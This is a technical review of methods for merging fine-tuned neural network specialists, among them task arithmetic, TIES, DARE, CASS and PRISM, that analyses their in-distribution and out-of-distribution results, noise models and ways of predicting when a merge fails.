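The handwriting dataset EMNIST also has a large effect on these averages. Zhang and colleagues list it with ten classes and 280,000 images, which matches its digits-only version, so it resembles the tasks that a merge's digit specialists were trained on. On ViT-B/32, task arithmetic with LwPTV scores 13 points higher than the base model on EMNIST. Without that dataset, its average trails the base by about 1.7 points instead of 0.6. On ViT-H/14, leaving out EMNIST turns its lead of 0.8 points into a deficit of about 0.3. Plain averaging of the ViT-L/14 specialists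 gives a broader gain, still beating the base by about 0.9 points without EMNIST.

### When high OOD accuracy means little

Zhang and colleagues also compared LwPTV with other ways of editing task vectors before task arithmetic, using ViT-B/32. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the base model each merged model kept on the eight merged tasks.

| Edit before task arithmetic | Merged tasks (%) | Held-out tasks (%) | Improvement kept |
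|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 51.3 | 50% |
| Trimming by size | 71.7 | 56.4 | 56% |
| Random mask | 49.1 | 61.7 | 3% |
| DARE | 49.1 | 61.5 | 3% |
| Keep layers with the largest mean update | 48.9 | 61.5 | 2% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.5 | 55.4 | 53% |
| Model Stock | 72.0 | 58.7 | 56% |
| LiNeS | 74.1 | 58.0 | 61% |
| LwPTV | 72.8 | 60.9 | 58% |
| LwPTV, each specialist with its own mask | 69.9 | 61.8 | 52% |
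| Base model, no merge | 48.0 | 61.5 | 0% |

The random mask beats LwPTV on held-out accuracy, but it does this by undoing nearly all of the fine-tuning, so a user could get much the same result by keeping the base model. OOD accuracy should count in a method's favor only if the merged model also keeps a good share of what the specialists learned.

The DARE result is probably weak evidence about DARE itself. With proper rescaling, DARE preserves the task vector on average, so it should behave roughly like task arithmetic with some added noise. In *CASS*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) merged twenty specialists of the same CLIP model and scored 61.4% both with and without DARE. Zhang and colleagues don't give a drop rate and report the best of three random seeds. Their DARE score matches the random mask's, which suggests that they didn't scale up the surviving updates.

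The random mask seems to have removed much more than 70% of the updates. Dropping 70% without rescaling would reduce a merging coefficient of 0.3 to 0.09 on average. Plain averaging uses a coefficient of 0.125 and scores 65.8% on the merged tasks, so a coefficient of 0.09 should score far above the random mask's 49.1%. If the random mask was much sparser than LwPTV's, the comparison can't show whether LwPTV chose good layers.

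The layer-size result is harder to explain. Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP task vectors for the same eight tasks were nearly perpendicular. If eight vectors of equal length are exactly perpendicular, each one's distance from their average is 94% of its own length. Scoring layers by distance from the average should then give almost the same ranking as scoring them by update size, yet the results differ by 24 points on the merged tasks. The specialists may all have changed the layers with the largest mean updates alike, or the two masks may have differed in some other way.

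#### Is LwPTV just a shorter update?

LwPTV also moves the merged model closer to the base, and its gains might come from that alone. The WiSE-FT row helps test this. It is plain task arithmetic with a different coefficient, since halving every task vector has the same effect as halving the merging coefficient. Zhang and colleagues searched coefficients from 0.1 to 1 for the halved vectors, equivalent to 0.05 to 0.5 for the originals. If they picked the one with the best accuracy on the merged tasks, 70.5% is the most that shrinking alone can achieve on that grid. LwPTV scores 2.3 points higher than WiSE-FT on the merged tasks and 5.5 points higher on the held-out ones, which is fairly good evidence that the choice of layers matters too.

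Pruning individual weights by the same kind of score did worse. It reached 71.5% on the merged tasks, and its H-score of 61.7 implies about 54% on the held-out ones. So restoring complete layers helped on this model.

With AdaMerging, another merging method, shrinking the coefficients accounted for three of the four points gained on held-out tasks. AdaMerging uses unlabelled test images to tune a separate coefficient for each layer of each task vector. It scored 80.1% on the merged tasks and 57.7% on the held-out ones. Adding LwPTV's layer mask changed these scores only slightly, to 79.8% and 58.7%, because the tuning raised the coefficients of the remaining layers to compensate. Zhang and colleagues then multiplied those coefficients by 0.7, which gave 77.3% and 61.7%.

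The drop rate also controls how close the merged model is to the base model. At 0% the merge is unchanged, and at 100% only the base remains. Zhang and colleagues found that as the drop rate increased, held-out accuracy rose steadily, while accuracy on the merged tasks rose and then fell. They recommend 60 to 80% and use 70% on all the image models. Their sweep of drop rates included the held-out tasks as well as the merged ones, so the held-out results may be slightly too high.

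The version in which each specialist keeps its own mask may be the better choice for a user who cares most about unfamiliar tasks. It beats the plain average on both measures, by 4.1 and 0.5 points, and slightly outperforms the base model on held-out tasks.

### The language version prunes single weights

Zhang and colleagues also tested the language model T5-large on eight held-out tasks. For this test they pruned individual weights, arguing that removing whole layers might disrupt how a language model builds up the meaning of a sentence. The result therefore isn't evidence for pruning layers in language models.

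The base model averaged 40.6% on the held-out tasks, and the specialists averaged 41.8%. Pruning raised task arithmetic from 43.9% to 46.6% and TIES from 48.0% to 49.8%. It also raised task arithmetic by three points on the merged tasks. Merging clearly beat the base model even without pruning, unlike on the smaller image models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language tasks overlap more in meaning, so training on some of them helps with others.

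A weak base model is at least part of the reason. Given the number of answer options in each of these eight tasks, guessing would average about 38.5%. The base model scored barely above that, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Of the 2.7-point average gain from pruning task arithmetic, 2.3 points came from RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 48.0% to 66.1%. On the three hardest tests of the same skill, every model stayed within four points of guessing. The pruning rate and the merging coefficient also came from a search, whereas the image experiments used a fixed pruning rate of 70%.

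### Keeping the heads and neurons a task uses (CASS)

A Transformer layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between positions in the input, and its feed-forward network processes each position with a large set of neurons. Each head and each neuron adds its own vector to the signal that passes through the model. Li and colleagues measure these contributions on a few unlabelled examples from each task:

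- A neuron's score is its average absolute activation multiplied by the length of its output weights.
- A head's score is its contribution on the task minus its average contribution across all the tasks, divided by that average.

A head that contributes 6, 4 and 2 on three tasks scores 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Li and colleagues compare heads across tasks because many heads are active on every task, and selecting heads by the raw size of their contribution would mostly pick these general-purpose ones.

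CASS keeps a specialist's updates for the top 20% of neurons in each layer and the top 20% of heads in the whole model. It resets the other neurons and heads to their base weights, then merges the filtered task vectors as usual. Eight examples per task gave nearly the same result as 1,024.

The scores measure how active a component is in the specialist, not how much fine-tuning changed it. If fine-tuning silenced an unhelpful neuron, the neuron now scores low, so CASS would restore its base weights and could make it active again. Filtering also lowered the RoBERTa specialists from 85.9% to 79.3% on eight language tasks, which keeps 83% of their improvement over the base. Specialists fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 kept 68% of their improvement at 0.5 billion parameters and 89% at 1.5 billion.

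For the out-of-distribution tests, Li and colleagues merged twelve specialist CLIP models and tested the result on eight other image tasks. They also merged Qwen2.5 models specialized in coding, mathematics, safety and instruction following, then used MMLU to test general knowledge.

| Model | Test | Task arithmetic (%) | With CASS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12 merged tasks | 66.3 | 71.5 |
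| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8 held-out tasks | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 12 merged tasks | 71.1 | 78.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8 held-out tasks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MMLU | 42.5 | 43.9 |

On images, CASS improves accuracy on both the fine-tuned tasks and the held-out datasets, so its held-out gain doesn't come only from moving the model back toward the base. But the comparison doesn't include the base model or the specialists. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the base would still have higher held-out accuracy on ViT-B/32. One of their merges, which had lost nearly all of its fine-tuning, averaged 66.4% on seven of these eight held-out datasets. A model like that would need only 6% on the eighth, a set of handwritten letters, to match CASS's average of 58.8%.

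The language gains are small. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The larger model gained only 0.3 points. Li and colleagues also used a single random seed. A variant that restricts fine-tuning itself to the selected heads and neurons gave similar MMLU scores, 46.0% and 43.9%.

Li and colleagues replaced their masks with random ones that kept the same share of heads and neurons, a control that the LwPTV comparison lacks. The random masks gave no consistent gain over task arithmetic on the merged tasks and made the RoBERTa merge worse. Choosing active components therefore helps in-distribution, but Li and colleagues didn't test the random masks on held-out tasks.

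#### Which parts hold the new skills

Several results suggest that feed-forward networks hold more of a specialist's skill than attention does. On ViT-B/32, filtering only the feed-forward neurons raised the CASS merge by 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 for filtering only the heads. Chopra and colleagues merged a small Gemma language model with its instruction-tuned version, keeping all the updates in one type of layer and 1% everywhere else. Keeping all the feed-forward updates gave 39.3% on a coding test that allows ten attempts, compared with 38.5% for ordinary TIES. Keeping all the updates of any one attention matrix gave at most 33.4%, below the base model's 36.0%. Feed-forward networks hold more weights than any one attention matrix, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

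A layer's depth also seems to matter. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *RegMean++*, improved RegMean by fitting each layer using the inputs it will receive from the merged layers before it. On eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, this method scored 84.4%. Using plain averaging for the first four of the twelve layers lowered accuracy only to 83.5%. *LARV* (2026) likewise reports that updates in deeper layers carry more information and conflict less. It therefore rescales each layer of the merged update, giving early layers less weight, without deleting anything.

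### Corrupted images reward different methods

A merged model does better on held-out tasks when it stays close to the base model, because the base model can already do those tasks and the specialists never trained on them. When only the inputs change, the merged model still needs the specialists' skills. Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of shift on ViT-B/32. For held-out tasks, they merged six specialists and tested the result on two other tasks, using five random choices of the held-out pair. For shifted inputs, they corrupted the test images of four tasks in seven ways, including motion blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.

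| Method | Six merged tasks (%) | Two held-out tasks (%) | Clean images (%) | Corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.2 | 50.6 | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 73.0 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 55.4 |
| RegMean | 84.6 | 48.3 | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| RegMean++ | 86.2 | 48.9 | 89.7 | 70.9 |

TIES is the best of these methods on held-out tasks but the worst on corrupted images, so a ranking from one kind of OOD test can't replace a ranking from the other.

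All five methods lose between 18 and 20 points when the images are corrupted, so they resist corruption about equally well. RegMean++ does best on corrupted images mainly because it is more accurate on clean ones. The table doesn't include scores for the specialists or the base model, so it can't show whether merging handles corrupted inputs better than keeping one specialist per task.

The right model to compare against also depends on the kind of shift. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) merges CLIP specialists trained on the same classification task in different domains and tests the merged model on a domain left out of the merge. It treats the base model as the lower bound and the specialists as the upper bound. But on Zhang and colleagues' held-out tasks with ViT-B/32, the base model scored almost twelve points above the average specialist.

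Sparsification can also lower accuracy under both kinds of shift. *MERGETUNE* (2026) starts from CLIP models tuned on a few ImageNet examples per class and tries to recover what tuning made them lose from the base model. In its tests, TIES and DARE generally lowered accuracy on ten other datasets. They also lowered it on shifted versions of ImageNet, most of all on sketches and on photographs chosen to be difficult. The tuning methods train small prompts or adapters, so the result may not apply to fully fine-tuned models.

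RegMean++ needs example inputs from each task to fit the layers. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it ImageNet pictures instead, its accuracy on the eight image tasks fell from 84.4% to 65.5%, slightly below the 66.3% from plain averaging, which needs no data. Its lead on images also didn't carry over to language. In merges of five Llama-3.1-8B specialists, it averaged 45.7 on the specialists' own skills, compared with 48.8 for TIES and 48.5 for plain averaging.

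## A controlled test of trimming, sign election and random dropping

In November 2026, Khan and colleagues at Intel tested the two main steps of TIES, trimming and sign election, separately on their text encoder. They compared these steps with plain averaging, DARE and joint training on the same test questions, and evaluated 156 models in all.

The encoder, Laya, has 421 million weights. It processes a text and a multiple-choice question in one pass and assigns each option a probability, without generating text. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples of decisions, such as how urgent a message is or which department should handle it, and used the result as their reference model. They also trained four specialist models from the same base model, each on the same examples plus one extra kind.

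| Specialist | Extra training examples | Skill test | Plain fine-tune (%) | Specialist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Option names rewritten or shifted | 951 questions with names on the wrong descriptions | 32.7 | 82.3 |
| HR requests | Twelve new HR labels | 273 new HR requests | 84.2 | 90.8 |
| Injection | Texts with an instruction to pick a wrong label | 106 texts with new instructions | 86.8 | 95.3 |
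| Long texts | 100 to 900 words of filler added | 106 texts with new filler | 66.4 | 91.5 |

A language model wrote and labelled all of these examples. A second model's labels matched 94 to 99% of the test labels, but no human checked them.

The main measure is the share of a specialist's gain that a merge keeps:

(merged model − plain fine-tune) / (specialist − plain fine-tune)

For example, the plain average of the four specialists scores 57.9% on the renaming test, so it keeps 25.2 of the 49.6 points gained, or 51%. Khan and colleagues average this share over the four skills. The result is noisy because some of the gains are small. The injection specialist's gain is nine questions, so a change of one question moves the four-skill average by almost three points. Khan and colleagues measure general accuracy separately, on 743 questions from six sets, and the plain fine-tune scores 92.6%.

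Nearly all the merges start from the plain fine-tune and add skill vectors, meaning a specialist's weights minus the plain fine-tune's weights.

### What trimming and sign election contribute

The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. The last column is the share of 1,065 test decisions on which the merged model and the plain fine-tune chose different options. These decisions don't include any from the skill tests.

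| Merge of the four specialists | Gain kept (%) | General accuracy (points) | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming only, largest 20% kept | 31 [21, 44] | +0.5 [−0.7, +1.7] | 5.2 |
| TIES, λ = 0.5 | 36 [26, 49] | +1.1 [−0.3, +2.6] | 5.5 |
| Plain average (λ = 0.25) | 52 [38, 64] | +1.7 [+0.3, +3.4] | 8.8 |
| Sign election only | 59 [44, 72] | +1.9 [+0.1, +3.6] | 10.4 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 64 [50, 76] | +1.5 [−0.3, +3.2] | 11.0 |
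| Sum, λ = 0.5 | 75 [62, 88] | +1.1 [−0.8, +3.0] | 13.4 |
| TIES, λ = 1.5 | 76 [63, 89] | +1.1 [−0.8, +2.8] | 13.4 |
| Full sum (λ = 1) | 42 [3, 63] | −9.0 [−11.7, −6.2] | 24.1 |
| Joint training, first run | 120 [104, 162] | +0.3 [−1.3, +2.2] | 10.7 |
| Joint training, second run | 116 [104, 149] | +0.9 [−0.7, +2.7] | 10.0 |

Most of the benefit of TIES seems to come from sign election. Sign election alone keeps 59% of the gains, compared with 64% when combined with trimming, a difference well within the intervals. Trimming alone does worse than the plain average.

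However, both steps also change how far the merged model moves. Whatever the method, merges that change a larger share of decisions keep more of the gain, until the full sum overshoots. A plain sum with λ = 0.5 does as well as TIES with λ = 1.5 on every measure in the table. Khan and colleagues picked both settings on the test questions, so both scores are somewhat inflated, but they show no advantage for sparsification over a well-chosen coefficient.

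Sign election gives a larger update than the plain average, which divides by four at every weight. The trim-only merge probably also divides by four, even where only one specialist kept its update, because its results are close to those of TIES at half strength. Sign conflicts alone could hardly explain the drop from 64% to 31%, because the signs conflict at only 12% of the weights where two specialists both have an update in their largest 20%. The drop may therefore be due more to the small size of the merged update than to any harm from trimming.

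Hitit and colleagues saw a similar effect of length when merging Llama 3.2 3B models. Raising the coefficient in TIES quickly lengthened the merged task vector, and scores fell as it grew. They suggest that the vector lengthens quickly because trimming removes small updates that would pull the average toward zero, and sign election stops the remaining updates from cancelling each other out.

#### Joint training

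Joint training doesn't fit this pattern. It changes about as many decisions as sign election, only about twice as many as the plain fine-tune, but keeps twice as much of the gains as sign election. It can keep more than 100% of the gains because the joint model is trained on every specialist's extra examples. On HR requests, the first run kept 139%.

Combining the specialists' predictions instead of their weights didn't close the gap. Six such ensembles kept between 26% and 54% of the gains. The best ones used the prediction of whichever model was most confident. Averaging the probabilities did worse, perhaps because three models without the relevant skill can outweigh the one that has it.

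Joint training doesn't always win so clearly. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two Qwen3-8B agents on easier and harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores. The joint model completed 16.1% of 168 test tasks and TIES completed 14.3%, a gap of three tasks. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the joint model was clearly ahead, at 0.54 against 0.45. The completion rate may therefore be too coarse to separate the models.

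### Why the full sum fails

Much of the damage follows from treating each run's weights as signal plus random noise, as for model soups. A skill vector then contains the specialist's noise minus the plain fine-tune's noise. Adding λ times all four skill vectors back to the plain fine-tune leaves this noise in the merged model:

(1 − 4λ) n₀ + λ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

Here n₀ is the noise in the plain fine-tune, and n₁ to n₄ are the noise in the four specialists. If all five are independent and equally long, the expected squared length of the total noise is (1 − 4λ)² + 4λ² times that of a single run's noise.

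| λ | Noise relative to one run | General accuracy against the plain fine-tune (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | +1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +1.1 |
| 1 | 13 | −9.0 |

The plain average cancels n₀, while the full sum leaves −3n₀. One measurement supports the model. Khan and colleagues took two more runs of the plain recipe and subtracted the first run from each. The two differences had a cosine similarity of 0.50, as the model predicts when half of each difference is the same noise.

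Cancelling noise doesn't guarantee much better accuracy, though. Averaging four runs of the plain recipe improved general accuracy by only 0.3 points [−0.6, +1.3] over the mean of the individual runs. Averaging pairs of renaming specialists from different runs gained 1.1 points [+0.6, +1.7].

The full sum's 42% share of the gains is noisy. On the injection test, the full sum scored two questions below the plain fine-tune, which counts as −22%. On the other three skills, it kept an average of 64% of the gains, compared with 54% for the plain average. Replacing the renaming specialist with one from another run raised the full sum's overall share from 42% to 57% or 66%, depending on the run. The same swaps changed the plain average's share much less, from 52% to 55% or 46%.

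#### Why random dropping doesn't repair it

DARE preserves each update's average value, so if the full sum fails because the average move is too long, DARE should fail in the same way and add some noise, as it did here. The results below are averages over several random masks.

| Merge | Gain kept (%) | General accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, nothing dropped | 42 | −9.0 |
| λ = 1, 50% dropped, rescaled | 44 | −9.6 |
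| λ = 1, 90% dropped, rescaled | 38 | −9.5 |
| λ = 1, 90% dropped, not rescaled | 22 | +0.2 |
| λ = 0.25, nothing dropped | 52 | +1.7 |
| λ = 0.25, 90% dropped, rescaled | 51 | +1.5 |

Without rescaling, randomly dropping 90% of the updates cuts the average change to a tenth, much as a coefficient of 0.1 would. General accuracy recovers, but most of the specialists' gains disappear. A plain average scaled down to the same length would keep about 21% of those gains, almost the same as the 22% measured with dropping.

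The last two rows show that random dropping with rescaling (DARE) does little harm when the coefficient suits the merge. The updates have a root-mean-square size of only about 0.00035, so DARE adds little noise, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that it works when updates are small. The updates here are redundant enough to drop, but dropping them doesn't reduce interference.

### How much of a skill vector is skill

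Khan and colleagues trained three models with each of two recipes, the renaming one and one that stopped shuffling the answer options. They subtracted a different plain run from each, so that no two vectors shared the same seed noise, the random variation between training runs. The renaming vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with one another, and the no-shuffling vectors 0.02. If each vector is a fixed signal plus independent noise, this cosine estimates the signal's share of the vector's squared length. On this basis, they attribute about 3% of a skill vector to the recipe and the rest to seed noise.

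Even 3% may be too high, because vectors from the two different recipes also had a cosine of 0.02. The other three specialists had one run each, so their shares are unknown.

A small share makes trimming less likely to help. If the signal and the noise both follow bell curves, keeping the largest 20% of updates preserves about 65% of each, so trimming doesn't filter out the noise. Trimming would help only if the signal were concentrated in unusually large updates.

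But the other 97% may still be useful, because two runs can learn the same behaviour through different weight changes, which this method counts as noise. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compared repeat runs of CLIP image models fine-tuned with low-rank updates. Their weight changes had cosines of 0.14 to 0.24, while the changes in how they matched images to text had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports cosines of 0.07 to 0.36 between repeat runs with LoRA, but found no rise in loss along the straight line between their weights.

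Adding the skill vectors to two other plain runs, which had never seen the extra examples, gave them 61 to 103% of the specialists' gains. The skills transfer fairly well between runs, but the test added each vector in full, so it doesn't show that the repeatable 3% is enough.

#### Sign agreement from a shared reference

The specialists' skill vectors agree in sign at 66.5% of the weights that both changed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of the excess comes from subtracting the same plain fine-tune from each specialist, rather than from cooperation between skills. Where noise in the plain fine-tune pushed a weight up, the subtraction tends to make every skill vector negative at that weight.

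For two bell-shaped vectors with cosine c, the expected share of matching signs is

1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

The task vectors of different specialists have an average cosine of 0.45, for which the formula predicts 65% sign agreement, close to the measured figure. The formula also works for McClendon's agents, whose task vectors are measured from the true base model. Their cosine of 0.061 predicts 51.9% agreement, which equals the measured share.

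The choice of reference made little difference to TIES itself. When Khan and colleagues measured the changes from the base model instead, TIES kept 60% of the gains [44, 76].

#### Large updates that carried no skill

The layers on top of the encoder, which score the answer options, contain 6% of the weights but account for about half of each skill vector's squared length. Their updates are roughly four times as large as those elsewhere, probably because Khan and colleagues trained these layers with four times the encoder's learning rate.

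Copying only these top layers from a specialist into the plain fine-tune kept none of the gain on any of the four skills. Copying only the lower half of the encoder, with its input embeddings, kept 78% of the gain for renaming, 100% for HR requests, 44% for injection and 98% for long texts. So the size of an update can depend more on the training settings than on how much the update matters to the skill.

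This version of TIES avoids part of this problem because it ranks updates within each block of weights. A single ranking over the whole model would take much of its 20% from the top layers. None of the 156 models was made by removing only the largest updates, or both the largest and the smallest, so the experiments don't test Model Breadcrumbs' removal of the largest updates.

### Predictions that failed

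Before the later experiments, Khan and colleagues turned common explanations of merging into ten predictions with numerical thresholds. One held, that joint training would keep at least 10 points more of the gains than the plain average. Another held partly, because only two of the four skill vectors transferred at least 70% of their gain to other plain runs. Seven failed, including these:

- DARE would recover at least 3 points of the full sum's lost general accuracy.
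- The best prediction ensemble would keep at least 10 points more of the gains than the best merge.
- Swapping one specialist for another run of the same recipe would change the gain kept by less than 5 points.
- Skills that the base model already had would merge better. The rank correlation was zero, but it came from only four skills.
- Models further apart would have a larger dip in accuracy between them. Across 22 pairs, the rank correlation was −0.34 [−0.69, +0.12].

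They also expected specialists whose task vectors were closer to perpendicular to merge better, but couldn't test this because all six pairs had cosine similarities between 0.42 and 0.47.

The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and several tests were small. All the specialists came from one base model and shared most of their training examples, which should make them easier to merge than unrelated public checkpoints.

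### Results on unfamiliar text and tasks

Khan and colleagues tested shifted inputs with 156 code-mixed support tickets, which combine English with Hindi, Spanish or Arabic written in Latin letters. The training data included the task, choosing a department, but not this kind of text. For held-out tasks, they used 800 questions from public benchmarks of science, general knowledge and common sense. The table also includes 322 tickets in twelve languages, which are a milder shift because the training data contained some non-English text.

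| Model | Code-mixed tickets (%) | Tickets in twelve languages (%) | Benchmark questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.6 | 61.2 | 36.4 |
| Plain fine-tune | 96.2 | 73.6 | 36.5 |
| Average specialist | 94.9 | 77.9 | 35.5 |
| Plain average | 95.5 | 78.0 | 36.2 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 93.6 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Full sum | 89.1 | 67.4 | 35.9 |
| DARE, λ = 1, 90% dropped | 89.7 | 66.4 | 34.2 |
| Joint training, first run | 93.6 | 77.3 | 36.6 |
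| Joint training, second run | 95.5 | 73.3 | 37.6 |

On code-mixed tickets, the plain average loses 0.6 points (one ticket) against the plain fine-tune, TIES loses 2.6 (four tickets) and the full sum loses 7.1 (eleven tickets). Khan and Kumar K S (2026), who describe the ticket collection in *PolyRoute*, give an interval of 91.9 to 98.2% for the plain fine-tune. They also calculate that, if two models disagree on 3% of the tickets, the test can reliably detect only differences of 4.7 points or more. The loss from TIES is too small to count as evidence against it. The full sum's loss is more believable because the same merge also lost nine points of general accuracy.

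Across the twelve languages, the plain average scores 4.4 points higher than the plain fine-tune, but the specialists do equally well on average. So merging shows no benefit over keeping a single specialist on either set of tickets.

Moving back toward the base model didn't help here either. Halving the plain fine-tune's task vector lowered accuracy on the twelve languages from 73.6% to 71.7%, and general accuracy from 92.6% to 89.6%. In the WiSE-FT experiments, the same step improved CLIP on shifted images, but CLIP's base model was already strong on them, whereas Laya's base model is much weaker than its fine-tuned versions on both kinds of ticket.

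The models' scores on the benchmark questions are too close to tell the models apart. Khan and colleagues describe the base model as near chance, although guessing among four options would give about 25%. Fine-tuning barely changed the base model's score. With 800 questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the small differences between merges could easily be noise.

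## Averaging first and shrinking afterwards (PRISM)

TIES, DARE and Breadcrumbs prune each task vector before combining them, by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the specialists disagree. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) propose PRISM, which averages the task vectors first and then prunes the average. PRISM is for language-model merges that score far below the base model. Lee and colleagues also tried to predict these failures from the weights alone.

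### Disagreement as variance

Let m be the average of K specialists' updates to one weight. Expanding the squared distances from that average gives

(1/K) Σ (τ_k − m)² = (1/K) Σ τ_k² − 2m · m + m² = (1/K) Σ τ_k² − m²

The left side is the variance of the updates across specialists. The right side is the mean squared update minus the squared mean update, the part of the updates' squared size that averaging removes. Lee and colleagues call this quantity interference, but it is a proxy computed from weights and doesn't measure lost performance.

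In the ten-weight example, the variance is 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25 at weight 1 and about 0.055 at weight 3. The variances at all ten weights add up to 0.49, which equals the plain average's rise in combined loss when every weight has a curvature of 1. The two numbers differ when the curvature is uneven.

Variance can arise because specialists pull a weight in opposite directions, or because one moves it much further than the others. To separate these, Lee and colleagues add up the positive updates at a weight (P) and the sizes of the negative ones (N), and define

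cancellation = the smaller of (2/K) · min(P, N)² and the variance

The rest of the variance is one-sided change.

| Weight | A's update | B's update | Average | Variance | Cancellation | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.22 | −0.015 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.007 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.165 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
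| 8 | −0.12 | −0.80 | −0.46 | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |

The variance is almost all one-sided at weight 1 and mostly cancellation at weight 3. Weights 1 and 8, which have the two extreme updates (the largest tenth of each vector), account for 75% of the total variance, nearly all of it one-sided. Such an extreme update could be noise from one training run or a skill that only one specialist has, and the variance is the same in both cases.

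*FuseChat* (Wan, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite, keeping the updates that vary most between models as "distinctive and significant strengths". It merged five chat models trained from one 7B model. Without this selection, the merged model's win rate on 805 instructions fell from 17.2% to 15.7%. But the win rate rose to 16.6% when updates with minority signs were also kept, so the evidence for keeping high-variance updates is weak.

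### A score for merges that fail

Like the analysis of soups, the score treats each specialist's update as a shared signal plus independent noise. If the noise has variance v, averaging K specialists and multiplying by a coefficient c leaves noise with a standard deviation of c√(v/K). Lee and colleagues replace the unknown v with V, the measured variance averaged over the merged weights:

score = c √(V/K)

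Here c, which defaults to 1/K, multiplies the average of the task vectors, not their sum. With two specialists, "task arithmetic" in these experiments therefore applies only half of the plain average. By default, Lee and colleagues also shorten every task vector to the length of the shortest before averaging, and merge only the feed-forward weights.

The shared-signal assumption is doubtful for specialists in different tasks, because a skill that only one model has counts as noise. The score also ignores curvature, so it doesn't measure whether the model is sensitive to the weights that moved.

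They tested the score on 22 merges of two to eight specialists from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They evaluated each merge by its average over six benchmarks covering school mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, truthfulness and common sense. A merge counted as failed if its average fell more than ten points below its base model's or its perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 100. Seven merges failed, and the other fifteen averaged no more than about a point below the base. A cut-off of 0.0019 on the score flagged five of the seven failures and none of the other fifteen merges.

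Lee and colleagues set the cut-off after seeing nine of these results, so the fairer test is the fourteen predictions they made before evaluating the merges. Twelve were correct, including three of the five failures and all nine harmless merges. Always predicting "harmless" would have been correct nine times.

The failures it caught are also very similar, since all four flagged merges of public models contain a Qwen2.5 Coder specialist. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) leaves Qwen2.5 out of its experiments because the Coder model had so much extra training that it became harder to merge. Lee and colleagues scored 28 other public pairs, none with a code specialist, and every score was below half the cut-off.

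They built the fifth flagged merge themselves to see how training length matters. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. Over the first billion tokens of each copy's training, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, reaching 0.0007, and the merge was harmless. If that growth had continued, the score would have crossed the cut-off at about 7.5 billion tokens. Another billion tokens at five times the learning rate raised it to 0.0052. Both specialists kept improving on their own text, but their merge reached only 35.8, compared with 56.1 for the base model.

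*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found a related pattern in language models. Longer training reduced the specialists' bias but increased the variance between them. Plain averaging passed this variance on to the merged model, and sparsification reduced it.

### Size predicted failure better than disagreement

Sign conflict tended to be higher in harmless merges than in failed ones. Lee and colleagues measured how often each statistic ranked a failed merge above a harmless one, where chance is 50%. The variance score did so 98% of the time, cancellation as a share of the variance 25%, and variance as a share of the mean squared update only 8%. In the Qwen2.5-7B mathematics and code merge, this last share tracks sign disagreement across layers almost exactly.

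This is probably because the share of cancellation doesn't measure how large the task vectors are. Two short, unrelated task vectors disagree in sign at half their weights, but adding them hardly changes the model. The merge with the highest share of cancellation, 72%, combined eight specialists and scored within 0.1 points of its base.

When Lee and colleagues replaced the variance in the score with either the mean squared update or the squared mean update, the score separated all 22 outcomes. They made this comparison after seeing the results, but it suggests that a merge fails mainly because it moves the weights a long way, whether or not the specialists agree.

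One of the two missed failures, a merge of Qwen2.5-7B Coder with its own instruction-tuned version, supports this. Their task vectors are so similar that the variance was small and half their average lies roughly halfway from the base to Coder. The merge scored 39.3, compared with 68.1 for the base and 64.8 for Coder. Conflict between the two specialists can hardly explain this low score. Either the loss rises steeply between the base and Coder, or half-changed feed-forward weights don't work with the base model's attention weights. The other missed failure, a merge of mathematics and finance specialists, also had low variance and scored 37.0.

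The size of the updates might also explain why weight conflict predicted so little in Cao and colleagues' merges, because all four of their weight measures were ratios or cosines and none measured how far the models had moved. On CLIP ViT-B/32 image models, Hidekel and Raviv likewise found that the cosine between two task vectors had a correlation of only 0.12 with the accuracy lost. A forecast from the receiving specialist's slopes, which requires unlabelled examples, had a correlation of 0.75. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared many such measures and found that the best predictors varied with the architecture and merging method, though gradient alignment was the most consistent.

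### How PRISM shrinks the average

1. Shorten each task vector to the length of the shortest, and average them.
2. In each layer, take the square root of the mean variance, σ.
3. If cancellation makes up less than 10% of the total variance, leave the average unchanged and go to step 6.
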